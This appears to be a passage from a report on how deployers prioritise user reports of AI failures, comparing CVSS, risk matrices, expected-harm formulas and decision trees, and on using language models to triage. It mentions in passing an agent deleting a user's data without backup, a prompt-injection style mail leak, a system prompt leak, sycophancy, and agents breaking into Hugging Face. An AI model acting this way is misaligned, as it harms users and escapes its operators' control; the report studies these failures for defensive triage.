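| Timing after a change | Claude Code and GPT-4o | With frequent updates, almost every complaint follows one |
| Conflict with passing evaluations | Both Anthropic cases and GPT-4o | Baseless complaints also conflict with passing evaluations |
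| Expert unease | GPT-4o | Testers may simply dislike a new style |

Specific detail was the most useful sign for finding causes, but it often came late. In August 2025, increasingly persistent complaints prompted Anthropic to investigate, but by then one fault had been active for more than three weeks. A team that waits for complaints to persist will therefore respond late. Testers' unease about GPT-4o came before launch, when acting on it would have spared every user, but it was the vaguest of the six signs.

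A conflict between user reports and passing evaluations is meaningful only if the evaluations would probably have caught the reported fault. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so passing them was hardly evidence against complaints about flattery. If a company has a good test for the reported problem and the model passes it under the user's conditions, the complaint is less likely to reflect a widespread fault.

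### Why these cases cannot show predictive power

All four cases ended in a confirmed failure. To know whether a sign predicts failures, a company also has to know how often the same sign appeared when nothing was wrong.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 groups of similar complaints a year, and 10 of them come from serious failures. Persistence is present in 8 of those 10. If it is also present in 80% of the 990 harmless groups, then 800 groups have the sign and only 1% of them are serious. That is the same rate as for groups chosen at random, so persistence doesn't help identify the serious ones. If it is present in only 2% of the harmless groups, about 28 groups have the sign and 29% of them are serious. Case studies of the 10 failures would look identical in both situations.

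Published failures are also a biased sample, because a company has to detect a failure, and usually explain it, before publishing a postmortem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. Failures that produced no useful complaints are the most likely to be missing from the published record.

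A related sign is that the user's mood gets worse. In the OpenAI study *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to find ChatGPT conversations where this happened. These were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. One case resembles the deleted files report. A user gave an ambiguous instruction for a spreadsheet macro, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows without a backup. The user came back to say that all the data was gone.

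Even if violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, flagging those conversations can still produce mostly false alarms. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of the flagged ones would, and the other 96% would be false alarms. Sheahan's comparison gives the ratio but not these rates. It also includes minor violations, such as an assistant ending almost every message with the same question, so it does not show that a worsening mood predicts serious failures. The method is also likely to miss flattery that leaves the user happier.

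A study of the six signs would have to start with complaints instead of known failures. It could work as follows:

1. Group reports as they arrive and draw a random sample of the groups, including some that staff would normally close.
2. Record the signs for each group immediately, using written definitions, before anyone knows the cause.
3. Investigate every group in the sample equally thoroughly.
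4. After a fixed period, such as 90 days, ask assessors who have not seen the recorded signs to decide which groups came from serious failures.
5. Calculate how often each sign appeared in the serious and the harmless groups, then check the results on later reports or at another company.

The third step matters because early signs influence which faults a company finds. Anthropic looked for a cause in August 2025 because the complaints persisted. If the complaints had stopped after three days, Anthropic might never have found a cause, and the episode would have counted as a false alarm. Ordinary company records therefore tend to make persistence look more predictive than it is. Expert unease would need a separate count for each launch, since testers give their opinions before there are any user reports.

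Such a study would be expensive. If 1% of groups are serious, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten serious failures. If eight of them showed a given sign, the estimated share of serious failures with that sign would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. Finding a hundred serious failures would require investigating about 10,000 groups.

A cheaper alternative is to use old records. A company could take all its confirmed serious failures, add several times as many randomly chosen groups of reports that apparently led to nothing, and show assessors only the reports that arrived before anyone had recognised a fault. The developers of vigiRank used a similar comparison. However, staff may have closed some of the apparently harmless groups without investigating them, so the company would have to reopen a random sample of those groups and test the saved conversations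 to estimate how many real failures they contain.

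## Deciding the order of a mixed queue

Nobody has yet shown which signs in a user report predict a serious failure, so triage staff have to order the queue with scores designed for other purposes. Suppose a deployer receives all six example reports on the same morning and has the staff to investigate only two that day. Which two it investigates depends heavily on the scoring method.

### Four rankings of the same reports

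The table gives each report's place under four methods, with the reason in brackets.

| Report | Number of complaints | CVSS v3.1 | Seriousness in drug safety | Microsoft's bug bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail leak | Joint 4th (1) | 1st (7.5 or 8.6) | Joint 2nd (no known victim) | 1st (Critical) |
| Self-harm reply | Joint 4th (1) | Not covered | 1st (possibly serious) | Unranked (in scope, no level) |
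| Dosage error | 2nd (9) | Not covered | Joint 2nd (no known victim) | No clear answer |
| Deleted files | 3rd (3) | Not covered | Joint 2nd (no injury) | No answer |
| Coding decline | 1st (400) | Not covered | Joint 2nd (no injury) | No answer |
| System prompt leak | Joint 4th (1) | 2nd (5.3) | Joint 2nd (no injury) | Not a vulnerability |
| What decides the order | How many people complained | What an attacker gains, and how easily | What happened to a person | What an attacker gains, and whether the victim takes part |

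A deployer that counts complaints would investigate the coding decline and the dosage error. One that uses CVSS would investigate the mail leak and the system prompt leak. The dosage error could kill someone, but it is not first on any of the lists, and it is second by complaints only because nine people happened to write in.

Meta stopped using user reports to choose most of its reviewers' work. The reviewers had often spent too much time on mild or harmless posts and too little on the most dangerous ones.

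Disagreement on this scale is normal even among methods that all rate security flaws. Koscinski and colleagues compared pairs of scoring systems and found that agreement on priority bands was close to chance, with kappa between −0.01 and 0.03. They concluded that the systems are not based on a shared concept of risk. A deployer therefore has to decide what its queue is for before choosing a score.

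### Expected harm

If the purpose is to prevent as much harm as possible, the natural measure is expected harm:

Expected harm = chance that the report is right × exposure × average harm per exposed use

Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, described a similar formula in *Hard Questions*. Facebook defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. Meta now orders its review queue by how severe a post is and how fast it is spreading, and adds the chance that it breaks the rules.

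The table applies the formula to three of the example reports, using entirely invented inputs. One point of harm equals 15 minutes of a programmer's wasted time. A stolen mailbox counts as 500 points and a serious poisoning as 10,000.

| Report | Chance it is right | Exposure per week | Average harm | Expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding decline | 50% | 20,000 worse answers | 1 | 10,000 |
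| Dosage error | 80% | 20 wrong doses | 500 (5% of users take the dose) | 8,000 |
| Mail leak | 95% | 10,000 mailboxes | 0.5 (attackers steal 0.1% of them) | 4,750 |

The least certain input is probably the share of users who take a wrong dose. If it is 10% instead of 5%, the dosage error scores 16,000 and comes first. If it is 2%, the error scores 3,200 and comes last. Nobody at the company has measured this share, and all three values are plausible.

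An estimate can still be useful if staff write down a low and a high value for each input. They can stop arguing about the numbers if a report ranks first across the whole range. Here the report's rank changes, so they know which fact to look for and can start by asking the nine users what they did.

### Putting death, theft and annoyance on one scale

In the table, one serious poisoning counts as much as 2,500 hours of wasted programming time, and many people would reject that equivalence. If a poisoning counts as 100,000 points instead, the dosage error scores 80,000 and easily comes first, although the failure itself hasn't changed.

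Changing the exchange rate would not solve every problem, because adding up points ignores who bears the harm. Ten thousand programmers who each lose 15 minutes will forget it by the next day, but one poisoned patient may never recover. Theft is different again, because the thief acted deliberately and may use what they stole to steal more.

Schultz conceded that Facebook could not numerically compare the impact of harms such as hate speech and graphic violence. The company sorted harms into categories and ranked the categories, which he admitted was partly subjective. For example, it would remove an ordinary nude image, but would move it up the queue if a man had posted it to take revenge on a former partner.

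However, a deployer that avoids numbers still has to compare different kinds of harm. If it investigates the coding decline before the dosage error, it has decided that the decline matters more. Written numbers at least let colleagues object to that judgment. The best compromise is probably to use estimates of expected harm only to compare reports of the same kind of harm, and to use a written rule to choose between kinds.

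### Why coloured grids can misrank risks

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a formula. Staff rate likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and the colour of the matching cell gives the priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. It also found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

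In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain his best-known example, a two-by-two grid. Risk is frequency multiplied by severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the dividing line at 0.5, and frequency is always 0.75 minus severity, so more severe events are rarer.

- An event with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15. One rating is high and the other is low, so the grid shows medium risk. The actual risk is 0.09.
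- An event with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both ratings are low, so the grid shows low risk. The actual risk is 0.14.

With these numbers, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so the grid always ranks such a pair in the wrong order. A coin toss would rank them correctly half the time, which is why Cox called such grids "worse than useless" in some cases. AI reports are also likely to include rare grave failures and common mild ones, since developers work hardest to prevent the gravest.

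Adding cells to the matrix helps only partly. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three conditions that Cox considered reasonable. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity should not turn green straight into red. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions. In that scheme, the lowest row and column are green, the cell for high likelihood and high severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

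Even this grid puts some failures in the wrong order. With the scales divided into thirds, a failure with likelihood 0.3 and severity 0.9 is green and has a risk of 0.27, while one with 0.4 on both scales is yellow and has a risk of 0.16. This happens because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight, so some curves always pass through cells of different colours.

The colouring is also awkward for safety work because every unlikely failure is green, including fatal ones. A company could reasonably colour unlikely fatal failures red instead, but staff should know that the grid would then no longer rank failures by likelihood times severity.

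Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The low-risk colour covered a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3, but real infections in different colours were still ranked correctly. The real data contained too few medium and high risks for a full test, so the researchers added four artificial cases, and only then did misranking appear. They recommend using the grids to inform decisions but not to make them. A triage team can use a grid to separate obvious emergencies from trivial reports, but should not use it to decide which of two yellow reports goes first.

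### The value of a quick check

Expected harm also leaves out how much work a report needs. Suppose a seventh message, a single anonymous line, claims that the assistant recommends adult doses of a painkiller for babies. Staff think there is a 2% chance that this is true. If it is, the failure causes 100,000 points of harm a week, so the expected harm is 2,000 points a week, less than for any report in the table.

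Testing the claim takes 15 minutes, because staff only have to ask the assistant the question in several ways. Investigating the coding decline takes 40 hours.

- If staff test the claim first, they finish the coding investigation 15 minutes later. That is 1/160 of a working week and costs about 63 points.
- If they test it afterwards, a dangerous failure may continue for another week, at an expected cost of 2,000 points.

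The benefit of checking first is therefore about 32 times the loss. If the test would detect only half of real failures, the benefit falls to 1,000 points, still about 16 times the loss. A clean result would then lower the estimated chance of a real failure only from 2% to about 1%, so staff should keep the report in case a similar one arrives.

The calculation assumes that the deployer can block the dangerous answer as soon as the test confirms it. If nobody could act on the result, the test would prevent no harm.

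Dividing expected harm by the hours needed gives a better order for any queue. If a pharmacist can test the dosage error in two hours, it scores 4,000 points per hour, and if an engineer can reproduce the mail leak in one hour, it scores 4,750. The coding decline scores only 250, and the anonymous message scores 8,000. This reverses the order in the earlier table.

### A decision procedure

A deployer can combine the methods by asking five questions in order and stopping at the first "yes":

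1. Does the report credibly describe serious harm that is continuing or that nobody can reverse? If so, someone acts immediately.
2. Is a legal reporting deadline running? If so, someone who knows the rules takes the case the same day.
3. Could an attacker use the flaw to do serious harm?
4. Do independent reports form a signal of a new or growing problem that could do serious harm?
5. If every answer is no, how much expected harm could staff prevent per hour of work?

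Within each of the first four groups, reports about danger to life go first, and the fifth question orders the rest. A report that stops at the first question may have a legal deadline, so staff should check for one in every case of serious harm. Before starting longer work, they should also make any quick check that could change the answer to the first question.

The wording of the questions affects the order of the queue. The system prompt leak is a vulnerability, so it would go ahead of nine wrong drug doses if the third question asked only whether an attacker could use the flaw. "Irreversible" also needs a definition. In its guide to SSVC, CISA (2022) counts physical harm as irreversible only if multiple deaths are likely or if the attack would probably destroy a physical system such as a machine. A chatbot company would need a lower threshold that includes one death or a permanent injury.

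CISA also gives analysts no "unknown" option. They choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which the guide says requires reliable historical evidence. AI companies rarely have such evidence, so their staff should be able to answer "unknown". They could treat an "unknown" on the first question as a "yes" for 24 hours while someone finds the answer.

The table shows where the six reports end up.

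| Place | Report | Deciding question | What could change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-harm reply | 1: a child may be in danger | The parent confirms that the child is safe and was not injured |
| 2 | Deleted files | 1: the files may be gone for good, and the agent is still in use | A backup restores the files |
| 3 | Mail leak | 3: an attacker could take other people's mail | Someone has already used the attack |
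| 4 | Dosage error | 4: nine users, one language | One of the users took a wrong dose |
| 5 | Coding decline | 5: no sign yet of serious harm | The new version puts silent errors into users' code |
| 6 | System prompt leak | 5: no documented harm | The prompt contains a password |

None of the four rankings at the start of this section gives this order. Its most doubtful feature is ranking the dosage error below lost files and a leak that nobody has used. Exploitable flaws come ahead of signals because the number of victims can go from zero to thousands in a day once an attack becomes public, whereas a wrong answer usually continues at a steady rate. This argument is weaker if only the researcher knows the method, and a deployer could then reasonably swap the third and fourth questions.

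Ranking the dosage error low is less dangerous because staff make a quick check with the nine users before starting on the files or the mail leak. If even one of those users had been admitted to hospital, the report would move to the top of the queue.

### One score or a decision tree

The five questions form a simple decision tree. The alternative is to give every report a single score. Software can then sort thousands of reports in seconds, the same inputs always give the same result, and an auditor can repeat the calculation.

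*CART* (2026) describes an automated system that finds failures in language models and gives each one a score of this kind. The system rates severity, blast radius (how far the failure reaches) and reproducibility from 1 to 5. It rates confidence from 0 to 1 and multiplies that rating by 5. The score is a weighted average of the four, and thresholds convert it into a priority from P0 to P3.

Adding the ratings can put a low-severity failure ahead of a high-severity one. Suppose all four weights are equal. The self-harm reply gets 5 for severity, 1 for blast radius, 1 for reproducibility and 2.5 for confidence, an average of 2.4. The system prompt leak gets 1, 3, 5 and 5, an average of 3.5, and goes first because it is easy to reproduce. If severity has 70% of the weight and the others have 10% each, the scores become about 4.0 and 2.0 and the order reverses.

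*CART* leaves the weights to each company, since a consumer product and a business system have different needs. Hellsten and colleagues warn that different weights in a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC can produce substantially different priorities. Scores are therefore consistent only after someone has made a subjective choice of weights, and the company should record who chose them and why.

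A detailed ranking can save work even when it is imperfect. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) tested this on 119 reports of possible flaws in JavaScript packages that an automatic tool had failed to confirm. Of these, 67 were exploitable. To find 90% of the exploitable ones, analysts would need to inspect 74 reports in a language model's order, compared with an expected 107 in random order. The reports came from program analysis rather than users, so the saving on a mixed queue could be quite different.

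The main argument for a tree is that it avoids false precision. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder et al., 2021), which sets out version 2 of SSVC, argues that "decisions are not numbers". CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within half a point, so the paper calculates that a score of 8.9, officially High, has a 40% chance of being Critical. A tree also gives a reason that a non-specialist can follow, such as "a child may be in danger".

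Analysts can still disagree when they use a decision tree, though. Spring and colleagues had six analysts rate nine vulnerabilities with an early version of SSVC. Agreement was good on whether attackers were using the flaw (kappa 0.81) and on technical impact (0.68), but poor on safety impact (0.12) and on the final recommendation to deployers (0.30). Five of the six analysts had helped write the method, so agreement would probably be lower among other analysts. Spring and colleagues then revised the questions but did not repeat the test.

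This may also be a problem for the procedure above, because its first question is about safety. A fixed list of outcomes, like the one drug companies use to judge seriousness, should improve agreement.

A tree can also put too many reports in the same group. When Koscinski and colleagues answered SSVC's last question with "medium" for all 600 of their vulnerabilities, CISA's tree put 8 in its top category and 37 in its top three. With a "high" answer, the top three contained more than half of the vulnerabilities. The medium answer put all 13 vulnerabilities with known attacks in the top two categories. This doesn't show that the tree can predict attacks, because one of its questions is whether attacks have occurred, and the team answered it from the same list of known attacks.

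Hospitals have much more experience with triage, yet they still often misjudge severity. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million emergency visits to 21 American hospitals that used a standard triage scale. Staff using the scale put about a third of patients at the wrong level and identified only 66% of the critically ill.

Nobody appears to have compared a score with a decision tree on a mixed queue of AI reports. Until someone does, it is reasonable to use the tree to separate emergencies from other reports and a score to order the reports within each group. An error in the score's weights then cannot push a report about a child in danger below a well-written report about a system prompt.

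### When staff can investigate only some reports

Any ranking leaves some reports uninvestigated. A deployer that receives 100 reports a day and can investigate 20 leaves 80 a day, or 1,600 in a month of 20 working days. If staff always take the top 20, most of those 1,600 will never reach the front of the queue.

NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, faced this problem on a larger scale. It used to aim to analyse every published vulnerability, but in April 2026 it announced that it would prioritise them by risk. According to ITPro, NIST gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software classed as critical. It aims to process the exploited ones within one business day. NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, so anyone can email to request a review of a flaw it left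 out.

The deployer could divide its 20 daily investigations like this:

| Queue | Investigations per day | Time limit for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent harm and legal deadlines | 4 | Same day |
| Exploitable flaws | 5 | 2 working days |
| Signals of serious problems | 5 | 5 working days |
| Quality and other complaints | 4 | 20 working days |
| Random low-ranked reports | 2 | None |

With separate queues, staff mostly compare similar problems, and a flood of quality complaints cannot crowd out security work. *CART* similarly stores an answer's quality separately from its risk. When the urgent queue has too many reports, it should be able to take places from the three queues below it, but they should not take places it needs. Any queue can use places that another leaves empty.

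Time limits can guarantee that every report gets a decision, but not an investigation, because only one report in five can be investigated. Someone who spends two minutes on each new report can read all 100 in three hours and 20 minutes. That person can answer the first question, send the report to a queue and, when the time limit expires, close it with a recorded reason.

Time alone is a poor target, as Schultz argued about Facebook's removals. A hateful post that a million people see in ten minutes does far more damage than one that ten people see in half an hour. A deployer should therefore shorten the time limit for a failure that reaches many users, even if the report is otherwise ordinary.

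Lowering the threshold for investigation catches more serious reports but soon uses up the available slots. In the Eclipse bug reports used in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), reviewing everything that one model rated Major or above would catch 95% of the Critical reports. But in a realistic mix of reports, staff would have to review about 74% of the queue, which for this deployer would mean 74 investigations a day instead of 20.

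Staff should fill the two random places from the reports they would otherwise leave unreviewed. A ranking can only pick up the kinds of problem its questions cover, and a random check sometimes finds other kinds. Over time, these checks also help estimate how many serious reports the ranking misses. Managers will be tempted to cancel the checks in a busy week, so the two places should stay reserved even when the urgent queue is long.

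### Containing a problem and fixing its cause

A deployer can often contain a failure, stopping or limiting the harm, within hours and before anyone understands it. Fixing the failure means removing its cause, which may require the developer to retrain the model.

CISA's guide distinguishes a workaround, which prevents exploitation without repairing the flaw, from a fix. Neither changes a vulnerability's priority in the guide's decision tree, though CISA tells organisations to track both. For AI failures, it is more useful to give each report two priorities, one for containment and one for the fix.

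For example, the deployer could block dosage questions in the affected language and refer users to a pharmacist. If the block catches 95% of the questions, expected harm falls from 8,000 points a week to 400, and staff can safely work on the mail leak before looking for the cause of the dosage errors. But if users ask 1,000 of these questions a week and 20 of the answers are wrong, the block also withholds most of the 980 correct answers, which is acceptable for a few days but probably not for months.

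The deployer could contain the other five problems without changing the model:

- Mail leak: require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address.
- Self-harm reply: limit the length of conversations and show crisis contacts when self-harm comes up.
- Deleted files: make the agent move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them.
- Coding decline: return to the previous model version, if the developer still offers it.
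- System prompt leak: remove any secrets from the prompt and change exposed passwords.

The last of these is also a complete fix, because the deployer wrote the prompt. The others don't change the model's behaviour, so staff should keep the report open after the complaints stop. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only days after staff closed the security holes they knew about.

When only the developer can change the model, the deployer should send the developer the transcript, version, settings and any test results on the day the deployer confirms the problem. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports rarely share them with others who need them. The deployer should also ask the developer for a response date and keep its own record open with the status "contained, waiting for developer".

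If the developer does not respond, the deployer can switch to another model or withdraw the feature. The right choice depends on how much harm remains after containment. A dosage assistant that still gives dangerous answers should go offline even if the developer promises a fix next month, but a mild decline in the quality of coding answers can wait.

A new model version may not fix the failure, so before lifting the block on dosage questions, the deployer should rerun the saved conversations on the new version enough times to detect a failure that occurs in only 2% of answers. If the model fails at that rate, the chance that 150 answers will all be clean is about 5%.

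## Using language models to triage reports

If the deployer in the previous section received ten times as many reports, the two-minute first reading alone would take 33 hours a day. Some security teams have had increases of that size, and companies now use AI for several parts of the work:

- Closing clear cases: HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, has AI agents that close spam, duplicates and reports that plainly do not qualify. They process close to half of its reports, according to Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*.
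- Routing: HackerOne's software also picks an analyst for each report, based on skills, severity and the researcher's record.
- Summaries: at Salesforce, a language model summarises the engineering background to each customer's bug.
- Reproduction: Elastic, a search software company, has a system that carries out the reporter's steps on a temporary machine. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes it.
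- Severity: Elastic's system also assigns a CVSS score.

### The rise in machine-written reports

Microsoft's security queue has grown tenfold to about 10,000 submissions a month, according to a conference talk that Ellis (2026) recounts in *Needle problem?*. The share of submissions in which Microsoft found nothing to fix peaked at 42% and is now 24%, or about 2,400 a month. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem does not exist, so these reports occupy about 15 people full-time. Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, argues that reports that look plausible to an expert but turn out to be wrong are slow to dismiss, while obvious junk is quick to close.

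The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, has received both bad and good machine-written reports. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, after the share of reports it confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen below 5%. Milder measures had failed. LWN reports that asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it, and that anyone curl banned could open a new account the next day.

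By April, the confirmed share was back to about 16%. That month curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem, although almost every security report now involved AI. Posting as bagder (2026), he attributed the change to better tools. The end of payments may also have helped, since it removed a reason to file careless reports. It did not reduce the number of reports, which in May arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

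Google suspended its open-source bug bounty in October 2026 over invalid machine-written reports, and an update is due in early 2027 (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source projects, paused its payouts in the spring because AI was helping people find flaws faster than projects could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* adds that the Node.js project then stopped paying rewards. Software that filters out false reports would help Google, but it would not give Node.js more people to fix real flaws.

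### False, exaggerated and valid reports

Many machine-written reports describe a real defect but exaggerate its importance. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), curl's developers checked 45 findings from an AI scanner and confirmed five as vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

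Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. AI use is much more common in security research. In *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the security company Wordfence describes its own programme, where researchers said they had used AI for about 66% of their reports.

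Maintainers confirmed a growing share of the AI-involved reports they decided, with the share rising by almost five percentage points a quarter. The odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, but using AI to write the report made no clear difference. These are associations, and language models assigned most of the labels, but they suggest that triagers should look for a working demonstration and ignore the quality of the prose. Triagers should also run the demonstration, since maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated demonstrations and only 5.1% of others.

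Rejecting every report that shows signs of AI use would discard serious findings. Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, led to a two-month coordinated response, and the security firm Calif found one of them using an OpenAI model. OpenAI expects such discoveries to "increase sharply" (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

### How models misjudge severity

*Narratives Mislead*, the October 2026 study by Feng and colleagues, tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine learning software. The study compared the models' scores with the CVSS values that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on for each report. The models received a plain request for a score, either alone or with an instruction to reason step by step, a worked example, or both.

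| Method | Correct severity level |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Medium" | 39.17% |
| Simple model based on word frequencies | 42.92% |
| Best language model with prompting | 49.58% |
| Best language model after fine-tuning | 56.25% |

Fine-tuning meant further training on about 4,000 other reports. The 56.25% is probably too favourable, because Feng and colleagues chose the training settings using the same 240 reports. With a sample of this size, each result also has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

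Most errors were overestimates of severity. In every prompting set-up, the model scored at least 45% of reports above the agreed score, and in the worst set-up, 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly scored more than one of the 25 Low reports. A queue sorted by these scores would mix minor flaws with dangerous ones, so staff would have to separate them by hand.

Feng and colleagues found three causes:

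- Models read possible harm as actual harm. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned what might follow. The agreed values included no loss of confidentiality, because the attacker had not read any data. Every model that gave a usable rating chose "High".
- Models read large harm as crossing an authorisation boundary. The CVSS specification describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files. Scope is "Unchanged", because Word and the files are under the same authority. All the models in the main test answered "Changed", apparently because the damage was so extensive.
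- Models read missing facts as the worst case. If a report did not say whether an attacker could reach a piece of code over the internet, some models assumed that one could.

The third habit may come partly from training data, since NVD staff follow the same rule. These causes are tentative because they come from a close study of only four reports, and nobody has counted how many of the other errors each one explains. Some errors may also be defensible readings, since published scores for the same flaw often differ.

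### Evidence from newer models

Seven of the eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, appeared in January 2025, so the percentages do not measure how well a 2026 model would perform. They are still relevant to companies that run a small model on their own computers because they refuse to send unpublished flaws to an outside service.

Feng and colleagues tried a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. It had the CVSS specification and a tool for running code, and it calculated every score correctly. But it still made the first of the three mistakes. In the report about changing an account's email address without a password, it assumed a full account takeover and scored the flaw 6.1. After another model rewrote the report to separate the reporter's claims from the demonstrated effects, the score fell to 4.2. The two published scores for this flaw are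 far apart, with NVD's below 6.1 and the bounty platform's above it.

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which GPT-5 and five other models scored more than 31,000 short vulnerability descriptions. GPT-5 was right about User Interaction in 89% of cases, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common answer. For Attack Complexity the difference was much smaller, 84.7% against 83.9%. GPT-5's average accuracy over the eight metrics was about 79%. If errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 15% of the time (0.79 to the power of 8), although a wrong metric does not always change the severity level.

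The six models often made mistakes on the same vulnerabilities, and combining their answers helped only slightly. A company that uses a second model to check the first should therefore not treat their agreement as strong evidence that the answer is right.

Elastic's system, which uses Claude, provides the closest test on complete reports from 2026. Its recommendations matched earlier human decisions for 85% of 764 reports. Elastic published the figure itself, and the 764 may overlap with the 3,300 reports it used to tune the rules. Agreement is also a poor measure when most reports are invalid. If 100 of 1,000 reports describe real flaws, a program that rejects everything agrees with a perfect triager 90% of the time. A company should also measure the share of real flaws its system would reject.

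Elastic found that the reporter's framing was the largest source of error for both people and models. Early versions of its triage system adopted the report's language without checking it in more than 30% of analyses. Elastic improved the results mainly by adding its own product knowledge, such as which alarming behaviours are intended features. Splunk similarly argues that a general model needs such knowledge to triage reports reliably.

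These tests cover software vulnerabilities, for which models have many published examples and a written standard to follow. None of them covers anything like the self-harm reply or the dosage error.

### Why known classes are easier than new harm

Salesforce uses a system called BugWiser for a different task, sorting customers' bugs into established categories by likely cause. *How AI Reduced Customer Bug Triage*, by Sethuraman, Ghose and colleagues, reports that BugWiser cut more than 300 person-days of manual work to less than a week, and that about 90% of its predictions needed no correction. These are the company's own figures, and the 90% may include errors that nobody looked for, because the system can accept high-confidence predictions automatically.

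The team began with language models but could not get consistent answers or reliable confidence scores from them. It then trained a smaller model on years of engineers' decisions and kept a language model for the summaries. Engineers review low-confidence predictions, and their corrections become training data.

Sorting of this kind is easier than judging severity because the classifier can learn from many similar solved cases, engineers can later check its answer by finding the cause, and a mistake usually means only that the report must be transferred to another team. For a new kind of harm, there are no solved cases to learn from. Its severity may also depend on facts outside the report, such as whether a child is safe, and if the company wrongly closes the report, it may never discover the mistake.

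A classifier trained on past triage decisions also learns the mistakes in them. If support staff had always closed complaints about long conversations as "could not reproduce", the classifier would close the report about the self-harm reply in the same way. It might do so with high confidence, because its confidence reflects how closely a report resembles earlier ones.

Elastic's system requires stronger evidence in categories where the company has rarely accepted a report. Suppose the evidence in a report is ten times as likely if the flaw is real as if it is not. The flaw then has a 91% chance of being real in a category where half of reports are valid, but a 34% chance where only 5% are. The adjustment makes sense if staff rejected the earlier reports because they were false. But many AI vendors reject reports of harmful output as out of scope, so a low acceptance rate in that category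 is weak evidence of how many were true. A company should calculate the rates only from reports that someone investigated.

### Dividing the work

Feng and colleagues recommend that the model choose the CVSS values and that ordinary code calculate the score. The need is clearest with small models. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), one model's written score matched its own CVSS values in only 3.4% of cases. Calculating severity from those values raised the share of correct severity levels from 20.8% to 43.5%. However, the calculated scores differed from the official ones by an average of 2.08 points, compared with 1.58 for the scores the model wrote. Using code makes the score consistent with the chosen values, so a colleague can check it, but the values may still be wrong.

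For a mixed queue of AI reports, a workable division is:

1. The model extracts information. It quotes the reporter's claims, lists separately what the evidence demonstrates, and names the missing facts.
2. Software adds what the company already knows, such as the model version and permission settings, and reruns the saved conversation where it can. Rare failures need many runs, which would be tedious for a person.
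3. Code calculates the score, or a range of scores if some values are unknown.
4. A person decides whether to close any report that could involve serious harm, whatever its score. Software can close spam and exact copies.

Giving a range of scores can save triagers from settling details that don't change the severity rating. If nobody can settle whether Scope changes in the mail leak, the score is 7.5 or 8.6. Both are High, so triage can continue. If it is unclear whether the victim has to take part, the score is 6.5 (Medium) or 7.5 (High), so it is worth asking the researcher.

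CVSS does not cover the self-harm reply, so the fourth step has to protect that report. The model should be allowed to move such a report up the queue but never to close it. This will produce false alarms if the model overrates harm, as most models did in the Huntr test. Feng and colleagues advise having a person check High and Critical ratings that depend on assumed consequences, a changed Scope or missing facts. That check would remove many of the false alarms.

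Companies differ in how much they leave to software. Bugcrowd has staff review every automated decision, and at Elastic a person makes the final decision on every report. HackerOne lets its agents close clear cases and sends a report back to a person if the researcher comments. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple decisions. HackerOne's arrangement suits professional researchers, who know how to object and have money at stake, but a parent who receives an automatic reply may give up.

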